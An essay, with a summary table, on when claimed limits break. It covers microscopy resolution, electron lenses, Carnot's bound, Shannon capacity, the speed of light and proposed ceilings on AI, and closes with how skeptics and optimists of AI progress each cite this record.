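| Claim | Kind | Assumption dropped, and how | Years | Gain | Cost | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light microscopes stop at about half a wavelength (Abbe, 1873) | Conditional | Far-field light: scanning probes | 109 | Detail of 10–100 nm | Surfaces only, point by point | Width of the tip |
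| Abbe | Conditional | Far-field light: superlenses | 132 | Small at ultraviolet wavelengths | Object must lie against the lens | Absorption |
| Abbe | Conditional | Uniform light: structured illumination | 127 | 2-fold | Nine exposures per image | Abbe's limit on the stripes |
| Abbe | Conditional | Linear response: STED | 126 | 5- to 10-fold | Intense light | Bleaching, size of labels |
| Abbe | Conditional | All points shining at once: PALM, STORM | 133 | About 10-fold | Minutes to hours per image | Size and density of labels |
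| Abbe | Conditional | Specimen of fixed size: expansion | 142 | Detail of 25–70 nm | Dead, dimmer specimens | Uneven stretching |
| Abbe | Conditional | No prior knowledge: computation | No general escape | Large only for simple, known objects | Steeply rising photon counts | Noise, invented detail |
| *N* photons locate a molecule only to *s*/√*N* (by 1930) | Conditional | Camera and even light: MINFLUX | 86 | 22 times fewer photons | One molecule at a time | Background, labels |
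| Two very close points defeat measurement (Rayleigh's curse, 2015) | Conditional | Recording where photons land: sorting light | About 1 | Several times smaller error | Needs a known, simple object | Crosstalk |
| Round electron lenses always blur (Scherzer, 1936) | Conditional | Roundness: correctors | 62 | 2-fold, later 5-fold | Expense, extreme stability | Chromatic aberration |
| Scherzer | Conditional | The lens forms the image: ptychography | 88 | About 5-fold | Thin, tough specimens | Vibrating atoms |
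| Electrons destroy a protein before showing its atoms (Gabor, 1948) | Close to fundamental | One specimen: averaging copies | 72 | Atomic detail of rigid proteins | Many identical copies | Small or flexible proteins |
| The same, for one unique molecule | Close to fundamental | None | 78, unbroken | – | – | – |
| One-pass transformers solve only TC⁰ problems (2022) | Conditional | Answering at once: written reasoning | 0 | Far harder problems | One pass per step | Number of steps |
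| Language models must hallucinate (2024) | Conditional | Answering every prompt: declining | 1 | Fewer falsehoods | Unanswered questions | Judging one's own uncertainty |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time (1999) | Conjecture | None: the claim was false | 27 | None in practice | – | A weaker conjecture |
| No program settles every halting question (Turing, 1936) | Fundamental | None | 90, unbroken | – | – | – |
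| Reasoning models fail on long puzzles (2025) | Measured ceiling | One model writes it all: voting on each move | Under 1 | 20 disks instead of under 10 | A call per move | Moves double with each disk |
| Training text will run out (2022) | Trend | People write the text: synthetic data, checked practice | About 2 | Continued improvement | Reliable checkers | Tasks nobody can check |
| Models trained on models collapse (2024) | Conditional | Discarding real data: keeping it | 0 | Bounded error in simple cases | Storing old data | Disputed |
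| A model's output adds no facts about the world | Fundamental | No new evidence: experiments | 0 | New facts | Time and money | Speed of experiments |
| Compute and experiments will stall self-improvement | Unsettled forecast | None yet | Open | – | – | – |
| Erasing a bit releases heat (Landauer, 1961) | Fundamental | Erasure: reversible circuits | About 50 | Laboratory circuits only | Slow, very cold | Scaling up |

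Abbe's limit held for visible light for 109 years, although Synge published a way around it 54 years before it was broken. Scherzer listed ways around the limit he had proved 11 years after his proof, and the first useful corrector was built 51 years after that. In both cases physicists knew which assumption to drop long before anyone could build the instrument. With STED, by contrast, suitable dyes and lasers had existed for more than 25 years before Hell looked for a way to use them.

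An idea may not lead to a useful tool even when the parts to build it exist. Superlenses worked within five years of Pendry's proposal but never became standard. Reversible circuits may never become standard either. Markov describes superconducting ones that, at 4 degrees above absolute zero, dissipate less heat than Landauer's bound, but they apparently don't scale up.

Many of the AI limits fell within two years, but that apparent speed is partly a result of how recent the claims are. Most date from 2022 or later, so those could not have taken 60 years to fall. A claim from 2022 that will last a century looks the same today as one that will fall next year. Some of the theorems also had an obvious way around them from the start, such as letting the model write out its steps.

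### Why broken limits are easy to find

People remember broken limits better than limits that held. Ilya Pestov, who compiled a list of the worst technology forecasts for freeCodeCamp, remarks that people mostly remember spectacular misjudgments. His list begins with the president of Western Union dismissing the telephone in 1876. Pessimistic forecasts that prove correct get much less credit. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky reviews science-fiction writers' old forecasts and treats Robert Heinlein's correct prediction that there would be no time travel as too obvious to be impressive.

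People are more likely to remember a claimed limit that broke than one that held, which is survivorship bias in reverse. Suppose that scientists claim 100 limits and 10 of them break (invented numbers), and that people remember nine of the broken limits but only nine of the 90 that hold. Half of the 18 remembered limits broke, although the true rate is 10 percent.

We could correct for this if we knew how much more memorable a broken limit is. In the example, people remember 90 percent of the broken limits and 10 percent of the others, a ratio of nine. The odds that a remembered limit was broken are 1 to 1, and dividing by nine gives 1 to 9, which is the true 10 percent. If the ratio were two, the same list would mean that a third of limits break, and if it were 99, only 1 percent. Unless we measure that ratio, a list of famous cases is compatible with almost any true rate.

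### Three limits that have held

**Carnot's bound.** In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no engine driven by heat can do better than an ideal reversible one. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and gives off waste heat at *T*₂ can turn at most

1 − *T*₂/*T*₁

of the heat into work, with temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 27 °C, that is 66 percent. A better engine could drive a reversible one backwards as a refrigerator, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

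Inventors have tried many times to get around the second law of thermodynamics. In the 1880s John Gamgee proposed driving ships with ammonia that the warmth of the sea would boil, and a senior US Navy engineer supported the idea. But the ammonia could condense again only somewhere colder than the sea, and the ship had no such place. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a subtler method, in which a tiny being sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing work. Physicists eventually worked out that the being must erase its records, and by Landauer's bound this takes at least as much work as the sorting makes available.

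**The speed of light.** Einstein's 1905 theory implies that if a signal outran light, some observers would see it arrive before it left. Two such signals could carry a reply into the sender's own past. In 1982 the physicist Nick Herbert proposed sending messages instantly by copying one of a pair of linked photons. His proposal led others to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. In 2000 a group in Princeton sent a pulse of light through caesium gas, and its peak came out 62 nanoseconds earlier than it would have in a vacuum. The gas had reshaped the pulse, building a new peak from its leading edge. Later experiments showed that a sudden change in the light, which could carry a message, doesn't outrun light in a vacuum. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured neutrinos from Geneva arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, an error they later traced to a loose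 cable.

**Shannon's channel capacity.** In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a channel with bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and random noise of power *N* can carry at most

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits per second without errors. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,100 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can therefore carry about 31,000 bits per second. Engineers have spent decades designing codes to approach the limit. A method from 1993 needed about 17 percent more power than Shannon's minimum, and by 2001 the excess was down to about 1 percent in simulations. Nobody has got below the minimum.

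Another limit of this sort is Turing's thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that follows a mechanical procedure. It is unproven, so it has weaker support than Shannon's theorem, but every known mechanical procedure fits it. *Practical intractability* (2012) criticizes proposals for machines that would exceed this limit.

### What sets them apart

Age doesn't distinguish the limits that were broken from those that held. In 1980 Abbe's limit was 107 years old and still unbroken for visible light, while Shannon's was 32 years old. Expert labels aren't a reliable guide either. Markov's table of limits, published two months before the 2014 Nobel Prize for super-resolution microscopy, lists Abbe's limit as "fundamental", along with Shannon's and the speed of light. Yet Markov uses chipmaking in the same article to joke that "some limits are formulated to be broken". Miller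 and Monticone describe Abbe's limit more accurately, as an example of the early bounds that theorists could derive only for very simplified cases.

The limits differ mainly in how much they cover. Abbe's and Scherzer's limits apply to particular kinds of instrument, so a different kind could do better. Carnot's bound covers heat engines of any design, and Shannon's covers every code, including codes nobody has invented. An exception to Carnot's bound or to the speed of light would also overturn well-tested physics.

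Even so, people have found ways to get more out of systems that these limits govern. A hydrogen fuel cell turns chemical energy into electricity without first making heat, so Carnot's bound doesn't apply, and at room temperature the cell could in theory convert 83 percent of that energy. In the late 1990s modems reached 56,000 bits per second on ordinary telephone lines because most of the telephone network had become digital, which let them avoid one of the conversions that added noise.

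If an engineer had predicted in 1995 that no telephone modem would ever exceed 35,000 bits per second, that prediction would now appear on lists of failed forecasts, even though Shannon's theorem still holds. Abbe's prediction failed in the same way, so the number of broken limits depends partly on whether we count theorems or the forecasts people drew from them.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

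There is also a bias in the other direction, because people take some mistaken limits for granted and never list them. No nineteenth-century microscopist seems to have claimed that a specimen can't be enlarged, so expansion microscopy didn't refute anyone.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, documented such assumptions in chipmaking, drawing on interviews with more than a hundred people. In 1977 experts began to predict confidently that printing circuits with light would soon reach its limit. The smallest printable feature is *k*λ/NA, and they took *k* to be 1. The image also has to stay sharp over some depth, which is about 0.5λ/NA². Manufacturers wanted this depth to be three times the feature size, so

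0.5λ/NA² ≥ 3λ/NA, which means that NA ≤ 0.167.

With the shortest wavelength they thought practical, 240 nanometres, the smallest feature was 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.

The optics was right, but the three-to-one ratio was only a habit. Manufacturers learned to work with a depth equal to the feature size, which allows an NA of 0.5. Lens makers found ways to build lenses that wide, and better light-sensitive coatings reduced *k*. By 1994 experts put the limit at 0.2 micrometres and expected light to be replaced within three or four years. They were wrong again, because chipmakers later used light to print much finer features. Henderson's case is good evidence of how hidden assumptions enter a forecast, but not of how often forecasts fail, because Henderson chose this technology for its "unexpectedly long old age".

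Henderson also points out that such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, because companies move their money elsewhere. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on printing with X-rays. In the 1980s funding agencies stopped paying for electron-lens correctors, and if the Volkswagen Foundation had done the same, Scherzer's theorem might still look unbeatable. Suppose, in the invented example, that people had seriously tried to break only 40 of the 100 limits. The 10 that broke would then be 25 percent of the limits tested, and the other 60 would not be evidence either way.

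### Clarke's law and other tests

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned the record of broken limits into a rule. He held that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible, and very probably wrong when calling it impossible. The rule comes from a 1962 essay, according to EBSCO's *Clarke's three laws*.

Helmholtz, who called the diffraction limit impassable, and de Broglie, who thought nobody would ever see the atoms in a crystal, were both in their fifties and fit Clarke's law. Abbe was only 33 when he published his limit, and Shannon was 32, but Clarke jokingly put the start of old age in physics at thirty, so his law would class their claims as probably wrong too. It would do the same for the Paris Academy of Sciences, which decided in 1775 to stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh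 (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat the conservation of energy as a prediction that every such machine will fail. Counted that way, correct claims of impossibility are very common.

Clarke's law also has an unfair advantage. One success refutes a claim that something is impossible and confirms a claim that it is possible, but no number of failures can settle either claim, so over time the law can only gain examples.

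In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to avoid this by excluding technologies that took more than about 70 years to arrive. By that standard, Abbe's prediction wasn't a mistake. Yudkowsky was looking for pessimism that was wrong but reasonable given the knowledge of the time, and could think of only two possible cases. A reader suggested graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Theory had implied that flat crystals were unstable, but physicists isolated graphene in 2004. The proof of instability seems to hold only for essentially infinite crystals. Another reader added that free-standing graphene does tend to roll up, so researchers put it on a backing.

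Forecasts of life expectancy make a better test, because experts have repeatedly proposed a ceiling for the same quantity. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that life expectancy kept exceeding these ceilings. The highest national figure had risen by about three months a year for 160 years.

But the fact that past ceilings were broken doesn't guarantee that the next one will break on schedule. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) examines life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. If the earlier trend had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average in the leading country. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains 37 to 52 percent smaller, and no group born between 1939 and 2000 was forecast to reach that average. More than half of the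 slowdown comes from ages under five, where earlier progress has left few deaths to prevent. Progress can therefore slow without reaching a hard ceiling, and it could pick up again. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that many experts thought gains were exhausted in the 1960s, just before great progress against heart disease.

A fair estimate of how often claimed limits fail would need a sample chosen without regard to the outcome. Karnofsky's review comes closer to this than most. For it, researchers collected the forecasts in about a third of the non-fiction by Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who were famous for reasons other than forecasting. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 percent of the time. Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that their record is quite bad, according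 to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Both reviews cover forecasts of every kind, so neither gives a failure rate for claimed limits.

### How each side uses the record

People who doubt that AI can go much further often cite limits that have lasted. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy discusses AI researcher Toby Walsh's argument that "there are many fundamental limits within the universe". Examples include the speed of light and quantum noise. These limits are real, but brains obey them too, so they can't rule out a machine as capable as a brain. They also leave a lot of room above that level, since light travels more than two million times faster than signals in nerves. Yampolskiy also points out that a program that plays checkers perfectly can't improve. This limit is tighter, but it applies only to tasks with a best answer that a machine can reach.

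The AI researcher François Chollet used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion. The theorem implies that on random problems, no method beats trying every option. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, calls this trivial and considers it useless as a guide to the limits of AI. Real problems aren't random, and human intelligence would face the same restriction. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about an argument that no intelligence can be best at everything. Even if that is true, a program could still outperform every human in every situation a human would ever meet.

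The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe claim much more. According to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), they say the mathematics of complex systems makes it impossible to build a machine that rivals even a crow. The announcement concedes that sceptics were wrong about space flight. Smith and Landgrebe accept that machines can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules, so AI's recent proofs in mathematics don't refute them. But their argument depends on the premise that engineers must be able to describe a mind mathematically before they can build one, and developers train language models without such a description.

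On the other side, the essayist Gwern argues that critics often assume a technology will keep its present form and parts, and so mistake the faults of one version for limits on all later ones. Apple's puzzle tests are a good example, since splitting up the task was enough to get past the ceiling. The argument doesn't apply to a limit like Shannon's, which covers every possible design.

Lists of failed AI pessimists also need checking. One reader of Yudkowsky's post listed several such pessimists, including Mortimer Taube, who wrote in 1960 that machines could not play chess. Another reader checked the context and found Taube meant that machines could not experience the game as a person does, so the first reader marked the entry as apparently wrong. The list also included the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who mocked chess programs in 1965 and lost to one in 1967. Yet Armstrong and colleagues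 judge Dreyfus's broader criticism of the AI of that period "very prescient". They contrast it with the optimistic plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field. Because leading experts wrote the plan, it should have been the more reliable forecast, but it was wildly wrong.
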